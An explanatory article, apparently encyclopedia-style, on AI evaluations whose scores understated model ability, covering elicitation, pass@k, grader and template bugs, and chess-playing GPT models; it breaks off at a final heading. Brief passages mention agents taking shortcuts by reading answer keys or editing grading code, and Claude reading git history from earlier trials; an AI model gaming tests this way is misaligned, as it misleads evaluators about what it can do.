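# AI evaluations later shown to have understated what models could do

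## How can a test show less than a model can do?

An AI evaluation tests a language model, or a system built around one, by giving it tasks, marking the results and reporting a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Errors in either direction therefore matter. Complaints usually concern scores that are too high, but between 2022 and 2026 researchers also documented a series of scores that were too low, on tasks ranging from chess to finding flaws in software.

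An *understated score* is a published result lower than what the same model achieves on the same task when someone tests it better. For example, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, then 95 percent after the test was repaired and the agent program was changed.

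### The parts of an evaluation

Even a small task, such as writing a script that removes duplicate lines from a log file, involves six parts. A problem with any one of them can make a model fail, although it is able to write the script.

| Part | In the example | How an able attempt ends as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The written instruction | It never gives the file path where the tests will look for the script |
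| Model | The trained network that produces the text | It refuses, or stops working without explanation |
| Scaffold | The program that gives the model a command line and feeds back the output | It offers no way to run the script, so a typing error goes unnoticed |
| Evaluation harness | The software that sets up the task, runs the model and grades the result | The computer it sets up runs out of memory |
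| Grader | Code that runs the script and compares its output with an answer key | It rejects a correct output because of a blank last line |
| Budget | A limit of, say, 30 commands | The run stops one command before the model saves its work |

Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found a missing file path. The instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked a specific location, so an agent could fail "through no fault of its own". The grader, which determines whether an answer counts as correct, can be code, an answer key, a person or another model.

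A model and its scaffold together form an *agent*, a system that can take many steps toward a goal. (Some sources call the scaffold a harness, which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness.) *Elicitation* is everything a tester does to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, agent design, sampling and budget. The budget is often a *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write before the run stops, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most results are percentages of tasks solved, but some are time horizons. A *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

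Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and checked their findings against published reports from safety evaluators. They cite benchmarks where errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and cases where adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10 percent. Google's Project Naptime, for example, gave existing models better tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

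Whether a limited budget makes a score wrong depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues note that if it is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that cuts the agent off early makes the score wrong. If it is meant to measure one particular combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is right, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of the model alone.

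The same test setup can also overstate what a model can do. An agent might find the answer key in a file or edit the grading code. Such a *shortcut* earns a correct grade without the agent doing the task the test was meant to measure, so shortcuts matter when judging whether a higher score is more accurate.

### What a failure is evidence of

If a model writes a working script in a test without taking a shortcut, it can write such a script at least sometimes. A failure shows only that the model didn't produce one on that occasion, with that prompt, scaffold and budget. To conclude that the model can't write one, the tester must also assume that the setup would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

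People ran into this problem early with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was a *completion model*: it continued whatever text it received, whereas a *chat model* has had further training to answer messages. Someone who typed in an exam question could get more exam questions back, since exam papers usually list one question after another. In July of that year, the essayist Gwern (2020) wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that most of the times GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and he counted those failures as his own.

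A test's settings can hide an ability as thoroughly as a bad prompt can. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token. A commenter in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* wrote that if the most likely tokens lead to a wrong answer, the model returns that answer on every run, even where sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. Repeating the test a hundred times then reveals almost nothing more about what the model can do.

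One objection is that no result could refute the claim that a model can do a task, because nobody can try every prompt and a defender of the model can always say that an untried one would work. An ability that nobody has ever drawn out makes no difference to anyone, and it may not deserve the name. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, an informal set of notes for users, advises that one failed prompt doesn't show that GPT-3 can't do a task, but that after several different prompts have failed, the user would do better to give up, at least for now.

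The objection seems right about hidden abilities. Until someone produces a better result, a failed test leaves the question open, though "no" becomes more likely the harder people have tried. If a model had a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would all fail only about 0.6 percent of the time, so a hundred failures are good evidence against even that modest ability in that setup. But they don't show whether all hundred attempts shared a fault. Anthropic's working rule is that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the task is usually broken.

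### A newer model is a different matter

Samuel Bowman's 2021 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming* introduced the term *underclaiming* for the wider problem of scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are. Its main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who sharply lowered scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by adding distracting text to its passages. Measured by F1, which reflects overlap with the correct answer, the best system they studied, ReasoNet, scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on one of the altered versions. Later papers cited this as a weakness of "current" systems, but by 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered questions.

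Bowman also objected to how people read test sets built from questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero on such a set by construction, and similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability. He thought misreading these results was also harmful in practice, because researchers who say a system doesn't work will find it hard to persuade an operator who can see it working, including when they later warn about real harms. He recommended that anyone reporting a failure make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

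All of this is good advice, but most of it concerns a different error from the understated score. XLNet's 69 does not show that ReasoNet's 39 was wrong. ReasoNet really did do that badly, and the mistake came afterwards, when people applied its result to other models. To show that the original measurement was too low, somebody has to go back to the original model. A documented case therefore needs:

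- a published score, or a published claim that the model could not do the task;
- a later test of the same model weights, the numbers fixed in training that make it that model;
- the same task, or the same task with an identified fault repaired;
- a higher score; and
- no shortcut behind the higher score.

The requirement that the weights stay the same also excludes gains from further training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8 percent. That gain is excluded because the training changed the weights. With the same weights, Codex's score rose to 70.2 percent when the researchers gave it 100 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved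 if any attempt passed.

### Counting several attempts

The name for this kind of score is *pass@k*: the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

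If a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Its pass@20, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds, is therefore about 64 percent. Most people would read that score as competent, but the same model scores only 5 percent when the test allows one attempt.

The formula applies to each task separately, and the results are then averaged. Averaging first can give a badly wrong answer. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50 percent, and putting 0.5 into the formula gives a pass@20 of nearly 100 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. Success rates varied widely across HumanEval problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In twenty attempts, the chance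 of solving the second at least once is 98 percent, and the chance for the third is under 10 percent.

Nor does a tester know *p* exactly. Putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased answer, so Chen and colleagues instead drew *n* samples per task, counted the *c* correct ones, and worked out what fraction of all possible groups of *k* samples contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

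Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. They used *n* = 200. With 10 correct out of 200, pass@20 is about 66 percent, compared with 64 percent from the simple formula.

Both versions assume that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who break this assumption outright by treating the test cases for a single submission as separate attempts. The environment can also break it in subtler ways. Anthropic mentions trials that failed together because they shared a memory limit, and trials in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the saved record of code changes) from earlier trials.

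Whether it is fair to count the best of many attempts depends on how the best one is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model gets when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of its k answers. For Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on having the tests. The model solved 37.7 percent of problems with one attempt, and 77.5 percent with 100 attempts when the tests were used to choose among them. It solved 44.5 percent when the choice among 100 attempts was made without the tests, by taking the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

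Counting a task as solved if any of many tries succeeds is fair when a correct answer is easy to recognize in real use, as with a proof that software can check or an exploit that visibly crashes its target. It is also fair when the question is whether a model could ever do something dangerous and an attacker can retry. It is unfair on a four-option quiz, where blind guessing gives a pass@20 of over 99 percent. Comparing one team's pass@20 with another team's pass@1 doesn't show which model is more capable, because one had 20 tries per task and the other had one.

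A customer-service agent needs to succeed consistently, not just once in twenty attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customers, introduced *pass^k* to measure this. It is the share of tasks solved in every one of *k* attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is *p*^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time gets through three trials in a row only 42 percent of the time. At *k* = 1, pass^k is the same as pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts, but as *k* grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. An agent with a low pass^k is unreliable but may still be able to do the tasks.

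### One wording out of many

Repeated attempts usually use the same prompt. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the wording instead. They took questions from six benchmarks, had a model rewrite each one in several ways, and kept the rewrites that other models judged equivalent in meaning. Human annotators agreed with those judgments on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they examined. A question's *accessibility* is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, and the distribution of these shares over a benchmark is the model's *accessibility profile*. A question is "reliable" if the model answers every tested wording correctly, "brittle" if it answers some but not all correctly, and "absent" if it answers none correctly.

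An ordinary benchmark score uses one wording per question, so it must fall between the reliable share and the share answered under at least one wording. Brittle questions make up the gap between the two. For the median model, 55 percent of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The share was 20 to 24 percent on two mathematics benchmarks and one for tool use, and 6 percent on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions that these models mostly failed under any wording. Lucky guesses may account for some of the MMLU figure, since each extra wording gives a model another chance to pick the right option. The models came mostly from open families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and none used extended reasoning in this part of the study. The strongest current systems may well be less brittle.

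Faghih and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question affects results beyond the randomness of sampling. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five samples per wording. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, rather than repeating one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success (pass@k) by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded (pass^k) by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On a fixed prompt, pass@k therefore tends to understate what a model can do, and pass^k tends to overstate how reliably it does it.

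The standard wording of a question can also make a model look more capable than it is. For the median model, the official result on about 15 percent of TruthfulQA questions was the opposite of what most wordings produced. Some of these results were failures, and others were successes that depended on the official phrasing. A tester who rewords only the failed questions will find the hidden successes but miss the accidental ones. The label "absent" is also provisional, because the typical question had seven to ten wordings, depending on the benchmark, and another wording could still produce a correct answer.

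## Were early scores on question-answering tests too low?

Several early scores were too low, even though a question-answering test is about the simplest kind of evaluation, in which the model usually has no tools and gives one reply. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers got much higher scores from the same models, first by changing the prompt and later by changing how they marked the answers.

### BIG-Bench Hard

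BIG-Bench is a collection of over 200 language tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65 percent of them. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected a harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) reports that they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and kept only those with multiple-choice or exact-match marking. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average rater, which left 23. Models therefore started with zero wins out of 23 against the average rater because of how the tasks were chosen, and Bowman warned readers about this kind of selection.

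The team compared two kinds of prompt, each starting with three solved examples from the same task. In an answer-only prompt, the examples give only the question and the answer. In a *chain-of-thought* prompt, they also include the reasoning, and the model follows the pattern by writing out its own reasoning before it answers. One task asks for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )". With the answer-only prompt, the model must produce "True" or "False" immediately. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it can first write that "not not True" is True, then use that to work out that the whole expression is False.

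Suzgun's team tested Google's PaLM and two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex. When the models wrote out their reasoning, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, according to a news report by Hecate He (2022). The number of tasks on which written reasoning moved a model from below the human average to above it may be smaller. The tasks were selected using previously reported results, so a model in the new study could have been above the human average on some of them even when it answered directly.

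Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, give both scores on every task for another OpenAI completion model, text-davinci-003. It beat the average rater on 6 tasks when it answered directly and on 15 when it wrote out its reasoning, so nine tasks flipped. Its average rose from 55 to 72 percent, compared with 68 for the human raters. The changes varied a great deal by task:

| Task (percent correct) | Random guessing | Average human | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
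|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 50 | 81 | 54 | 100 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 23 | 65 | 25 | 72 |
| Object Counting | 0 | 86 | 30 | 82 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 0 | 10 | 0 | 48 |
| Movie Recommendation | 25 | 61 | 85 | 81 |
| Ruin Names | 25 | 78 | 76 | 70 |

On Web of Lies, where the model has to work out who is telling the truth, it got every question right when it could write out the steps, but did barely better than chance when it had to answer directly. The direct score alone would have made the model look unable to do the task. On five of the 23 tasks, written reasoning lowered the score by a few points. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that the method helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and larger models have so far done little better than smaller ones. The last condition makes forecasting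 harder, because when larger models do little better, it looks like evidence that language models in general can't do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the prompt drew out an ability Codex already had or taught it the method through the examples. They closely reproduced the published scores on every task but one, then rewrote the examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the answers were still right. One rewritten example claimed that English doesn't permit multiple negatives and simplified the logical expression on that basis. On average, the nonsense prompts did almost as well as the valid ones and better than the answer-only prompts, so the model wasn't simply copying correct logic from its examples. The researchers also found logical errors in at least three of the original prompts, including one that changed −41 to −61 midway and then multiplied it by −3 to get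 123.

But the examples clearly helped. When Li and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 examples from other tasks, written reasoning raised its average by only 5 points, from 50 to 55, instead of 17. The nonsense prompts still came from the right task and may have kept a useful layout for the steps. It seems most likely that the ability was in the weights but took a fairly specific prompt to bring out. GPT-4, a newer model, needed less help. With examples from other tasks, written reasoning still raised its score from 67 to 81.

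However, models can earn some points on BIG-Bench Hard without reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder successor, notes that in the geometric shapes task, three line-drawing commands always meant a triangle. A model could get those questions right by counting commands.

Li and colleagues raised the average further, from 72 to 84, by having text-davinci-003 write code. An ordinary Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the model supplied the results of the rest. The score on Multi-Step Arithmetic rose from 48 to 100. When the model had to simulate all the code itself, the average ranged from only 57 to 63, so the extra gain came from the model and the interpreter together.

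### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

The marking of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, caused a public argument in 2023, even though every question has four options and one right answer. The AI model host Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. The leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published and put Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ahead of it. Analytics India Magazine reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised concerns about the ranking, and that Yao Fu, another researcher, ran the test without special prompting and found LLaMA ahead.

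Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running MMLU: the original code from the Berkeley team that made the test, Stanford's HELM, and the non-profit EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used. All three gave the model five solved examples and nearly the same prompt, but they worked out the model's answer differently.

One question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer is "A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism", and option D is "It reduced global use of the US dollar". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's most likely next token is "The", at 30 percent, followed by "A" at 20 percent, "B" at 10, "C" at 8 and "D" at 5.

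- The original code compares only the four letters. "A" has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
- HELM takes the most likely token of all. That is "The", so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. Suppose each word of the text is one token with probability one half. Option A has twelve words, so its probability is 0.20 × 0.5^12, or about 0.00005. Option D has eight, which gives 0.05 × 0.5^8, or about 0.0002. The harness picks D, and the model gets nothing.

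In this example, D wins only because it is shorter, even though the model gave the letter A four times the probability it gave the letter D. Evaluators can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens, which would make A win again here.

Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models:

| Scoring method (percent correct) | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
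|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely of the four letters (original) | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| Most likely token overall (HELM) | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| Most likely full answer (EleutherAI, January 2023) | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under full-answer scoring, the only method under which Falcon-40B led. Hugging Face points out that limiting the choice to four letters may help weak models too much. But that limit can't explain LLaMA's higher score, because the model did just as well under HELM, where it could have produced any token. Its full-answer score of 48.8 therefore understated what it could do.

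The older GPT-NeoX-20B showed the opposite pattern, scoring close to the 25 percent expected from guessing when it had to name a letter, but 33.3 percent on full answers. Perhaps it hadn't learned to refer to an option by its letter but still assigned the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones. The two methods that had measured LLaMA fairly gave this model its low scores, so it is hard to call any of the three methods correct for every model.

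EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Scores from different sources remained hard to compare. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM, the centre behind HELM, complained that model developers were still reporting MMLU results with non-standard prompting.

### DROP and Math-Verify

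Later in 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to the leaderboard. In this test, a model reads a passage and then counts, sorts or calculates using the information in it. The great majority of models, including those that did well on everything else, scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP traces the low scores to two faults.

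One error was in how the grader processed numbers. A user's report in the discussion of Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) gives an example in which the model Mistral 7B correctly answered "10", left a blank line and began a new passage in the style of the examples it had been given. The grader split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and the word "Passage" as a single item and didn't recognize the number. It had also converted the 10 in the answer key to "10.0", so the two didn't match and the correct answer earned no credit.

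The other fault was that the program ended each answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12. Hugging Face examined five models closely with the analysis company Zeno, and none of them got a single decimal answer right. The fault also lowered the F1 of models that copied the layout of their examples, because they went on from the answer to write a new passage until they reached a full stop. Better models were more likely to do this. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B scored lower than expected, while Yi-34B did well.

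As a rough repair, Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and rescored them. DROP scores then correlated with the models' results on other tests, as expected. This couldn't restore the missing decimals, and a proper correction would have required rerunning more than half the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP, so Hugging Face removed the test instead. The scores were certainly too low, but no reliable figure exists for how much.

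The leaderboard's mathematics test had a similar problem, and this time Hugging Face re-marked everything. The test had 1,324 difficult problems, and a model had to end its response with the exact wording "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models gave the right answer in other words or put it in a box, and the grader failed to detect it. The grader also mishandled intervals, matrices and percentages, and it rejected 0.333333 when the answer key had 1/3.

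Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the replacement, a more flexible grader that the company used to re-evaluate all 3,751 models. Models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points, but scores for Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, more than doubled. DeepSeek's almost tripled, because its models usually put their answers in boxes. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with Qwen derivatives right below them. The top four in the overall ranking did not change, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

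The leaderboard presented its scores as a measure of mathematics, and in that role they were badly wrong for any model that preferred to put its answers in boxes. After a user complained in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* (SandInTheDunes), the leaderboard's staff replied that such models didn't follow the format of the examples. One argument for the old scores is that following a format is a real skill, and some programs depend on it.

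### Chat templates and hosting

Faults like these have continued with newer models, although the cause is now often the software that runs the model. A chat model needs its messages in the layout used in its training, and a small program called a *chat template* puts them into that layout. The open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a new layout called harmony. OpenAI wrote *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* to help developers check that they had implemented the layout correctly.

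A user's post on the Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-20b reports that a mistake in the default template lowered some of the model's scores on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions. The template told the model that it could write to a "commentary" channel, which is meant for using tools, even when a request contained no tools. The user removed that option and reran part of BFCL in a mode where the request has no tools attached. The score on simple Python calls rose from 1.8 to 36.6 percent, and the score on one set of real-world requests rose from 3.1 to 36.7 percent. A test of whether the model correctly holds back when no function applies fell from 99.9 to 93.8 percent. The earlier score on that test was so high because producing nothing usable counted as holding back. These are one user's measurements, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed them in the thread, but changes this large are unlikely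 to be due to chance.

Most testers pay a hosting company to run large open-weight models, and the host can introduce errors. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which gpt-oss-120b's scores on the same mathematics competition varied by host. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* puts Amazon Bedrock 6.3 points behind the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and adds that later reported scores were higher.

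Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* shows that the host running a model can lower its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found empty or cut-off replies and token limits lower than advertised. Amazon Bedrock, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, didn't receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Some hosts capped gpt-oss-120b below the 32,000 or more tokens it needs to be tested properly. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after up to three retries as wrong answers. It doesn't normally do this for the scores it publishes, so the comparison exaggerates the harm from hosts that were only overloaded.

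In the same work, gpt-oss's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 percent as the prompt and temperature changed, which was no wider than the variation between repeated runs. For a reasoning model on a simple test, wording now seems to matter much less than it did in 2022. Epoch AI found that the hosting problems were worse for the recently released GLM-4.6 than for the more established Qwen3, so a new open model's scores are least reliable just after its release, when most people want to see them.

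## Can language models play chess?

Some language models can play chess at the level of a good amateur, but in 2023 a sensible-looking test could suggest that they couldn't play at all. Grant Slatton (2023) tried to build a GPT-4 chess bot rated about 1000 Elo. Elo is the usual rating scale for chess, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent against them, counting a draw as half a win. Slatton gave GPT-4 long instructions and descriptions of the board, and let it reason step by step. It still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

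Slatton changed his mind on 18 September 2023 after testing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that OpenAI had just released. He gave it the record of a game to continue and estimated its strength at around 1800 Elo. He tested it against Stockfish, a free chess engine with adjustable strength. It beat level 4, which he rated at about 1700, and lost "respectably" to level 5, which he rated at about 2000. It never tried an illegal move.

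The record was in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard text format for chess games. This invented example puts such a prompt next to a chat prompt for the same position:

| | Chat prompt | Notation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening text | "You are a strong chess player. Here is our game so far. What is your next move?" | White: "Carlsen, Magnus"; Black: "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"; WhiteElo: "2885" |
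| Game record | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. |
| What should come next | A reply to the message, with a move in it | The next few characters of the file, such as "Ba4" |

N stands for knight and B for bishop, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. The notation prompt stops after "4.", where a real file would give White's fourth move, so a completion model only has to continue the file. Since most games people post online are fairly good, the most likely move is usually decent.

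A chat template wraps everything a chat model receives, so the model never sees a bare file like this, and its training leads it to answer the text rather than continue it. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tried the notation prompt on OpenAI's chat models, which tended to explain things and sometimes never gave a usable move. Slatton's extra help may have hurt performance by making the prompt even less like a game record. A reply in his thread advised staying close to a plain list of moves, without board descriptions or step-by-step reasoning, although step-by-step reasoning had improved results on BIG-Bench Hard.

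Slatton's general claim that "GPT cannot play chess" was wrong. But his two results came from different models, so they don't show that his score for GPT-4 was too low.

### How strong was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct?

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes a small program that connected the model to standard chess software, and a bot on the chess site Lichess that anyone could challenge. On each turn, the program sent the model the whole game so far and played the move the model wrote next. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and played at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

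A flaw in the prompt came closest to making the model look weaker than it was. In PGN, "O-O" means castling kingside and "O-O-O" means castling queenside. When one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the colleague's move instead of making one of its own. Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

He also tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles. The puzzle database gives only the current position, so he found the original games and supplied their full records. The model did only about half as well when he replaced these records with absurd but legal games, generated by another program, that ended in the same positions. It may have predicted weak moves because the strange ones resembled weak play, or it may have failed to track the board. Either way, two testers could get very different scores using the same positions.

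Carlini gave no Elo figure. Acher did, after collecting 878 games with four OpenAI models on a budget of $100. Most were against Stockfish at estimated strengths from 1300 to 2000:

| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Elo, legal games only | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (completion) | 439 | 16% | 1743 | 1696 |
| gpt-4 (chat) | 94 | 32% | 1371 | 1305 |
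| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 30 | 93% | none | none |

The last column counts every game with an illegal move as a loss. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move in 16 percent of its games, but only 0.3 percent of its moves were illegal. At that rate, a player has about a 14 percent chance of making at least one illegal move in fifty moves.

In 49 of the 70 games counted as containing an illegal move, the model wrote "1-0", which records a win for White, instead of a move. It was playing Black in all but one of these games and, according to Stockfish's analysis, was nearly always losing badly, so Acher points out that "1-0" could be read as resigning. In other games, the model left out the new piece when promoting a pawn, or began a written comment. He estimates that if a program repaired all of these errors, 1.4 percent of games would still contain an illegal move.

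Leaving out games with illegal moves overstates the model's strength, because it removes many games the model was about to lose. Playing Black, it was rated 1809 on legal games alone and 1671 on all games. The all-games rating seems fairer for this model, though it also counts as losses a few games that a simple fix would have saved.

The choice of opponents matters just as much. Acher calculated a model's rating by taking its opponents' average rating and adding or subtracting an amount based on the model's score. If the opponents' ratings are 100 points too high, the model's rating will also be 100 points too high. Adam Karvonen, a researcher who trains small language models on chess games, measured the rating gaps between Stockfish's levels. With 0.01 seconds per move, level 15 won 65.5 percent of its games against level 9, a gap of roughly 100 Elo. With 120 seconds per move, the gap is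 about 300 Elo.

Acher estimated the model's rating at 1750, plus or minus 50, which he placed in the top 15 percent of Lichess blitz players. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 cut the all-games rating from 1742 to 1519. Replacing the famous names and ratings in the prompt's header made almost no difference, so the prompt's format mattered much more than its particular wording.

The model seems to have done more than recall known games. When Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, the model made an illegal move in only two. It also won 44 of its 45 legal games against a program that moved at random, and drew the other.

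### Why did the chat models do worse?

Acher thought training for chat was probably the main reason. He adapted the prompt for the chat models by telling gpt-4 that it was a top grandmaster and sending each move as a separate message, but this may not have been the best approach.

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* compares two such layouts directly, using gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that had done worst in Acher's tests. The study asked the model for the next move at random points in recorded games. Some prompts put the whole game in one message, and others gave each move its own message. Among prompts that reliably produced output in move format, the worst led to illegal moves a little more than 25 percent of the time and the best about 5 percent. At a 5 percent rate, a player would have only about a 13 percent chance of getting through forty moves without an illegal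 one.

With its single notation prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves about 0.25 percent of the time as Black and 0.1 percent as White. The chat model made them far more often, even with its best prompts. But its moves were not clearly different in quality from those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, as measured by how much worse they left the position than Stockfish's choice would have. The chat model seems to have kept more of its ability to choose good moves than its full games suggested.

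The study then trained the chat model further on good moves, separately for each prompt. The differences among the one-message prompts largely disappeared, but the models trained with one move per message stayed clearly worse. Commenters objected that the training may have been too light or used too few examples, and that the title overstates a result about one model and one game. These objections are fair, but the experiment does show that a short round of training does not always remove the disadvantage of a bad format.

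Another possible explanation is training data. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes an appendix to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which states that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. Karvonen guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from a similar collection. That would explain both its skill and its dependence on the notation, but it is unconfirmed because the appendix describes GPT-4.

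Other evidence also suggests that the training data mattered. Acher also gave a notation prompt to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI completion model, and it made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games, so being a completion model wasn't enough. Karvonen found that a small model trained entirely on Stockfish games played 100 to 200 Elo better than its counterpart. He cautioned that this model may have had an advantage because he also used Stockfish as the test opponent.

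In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. According to *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the gap between completion and chat models was much smaller in other companies' model families. If chat training alone had ruined a skill that all large models acquire, the other completion models should have played well too.

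A week later, Dynomight returned to OpenAI's chat models with better prompts. Willison describes two changes that helped most:

- The prompt included three examples, each with a game record and a good reply.
- The model had to repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

Repeating the moves makes the text just before the new move look like a game file again, even inside a chat. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and beat it in one game from 19 November that is recorded on Lichess.

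This result provides the same-model comparison that was missing in 2023. GPT-4o's earlier poor play had understated its ability, and chat training can't have erased the skill. Most likely, OpenAI's models learned chess from many good games, and the chat format made the skill hard to elicit. The experiments can't show how much chess was in the training data of other companies' models. Willison noted at the time that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any skill at the game.

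The prompt format may hardly matter for a model with little chess skill to draw out. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and found minimal differences between giving them the move history, the current position or both.

### Chess in 2025 and 2026

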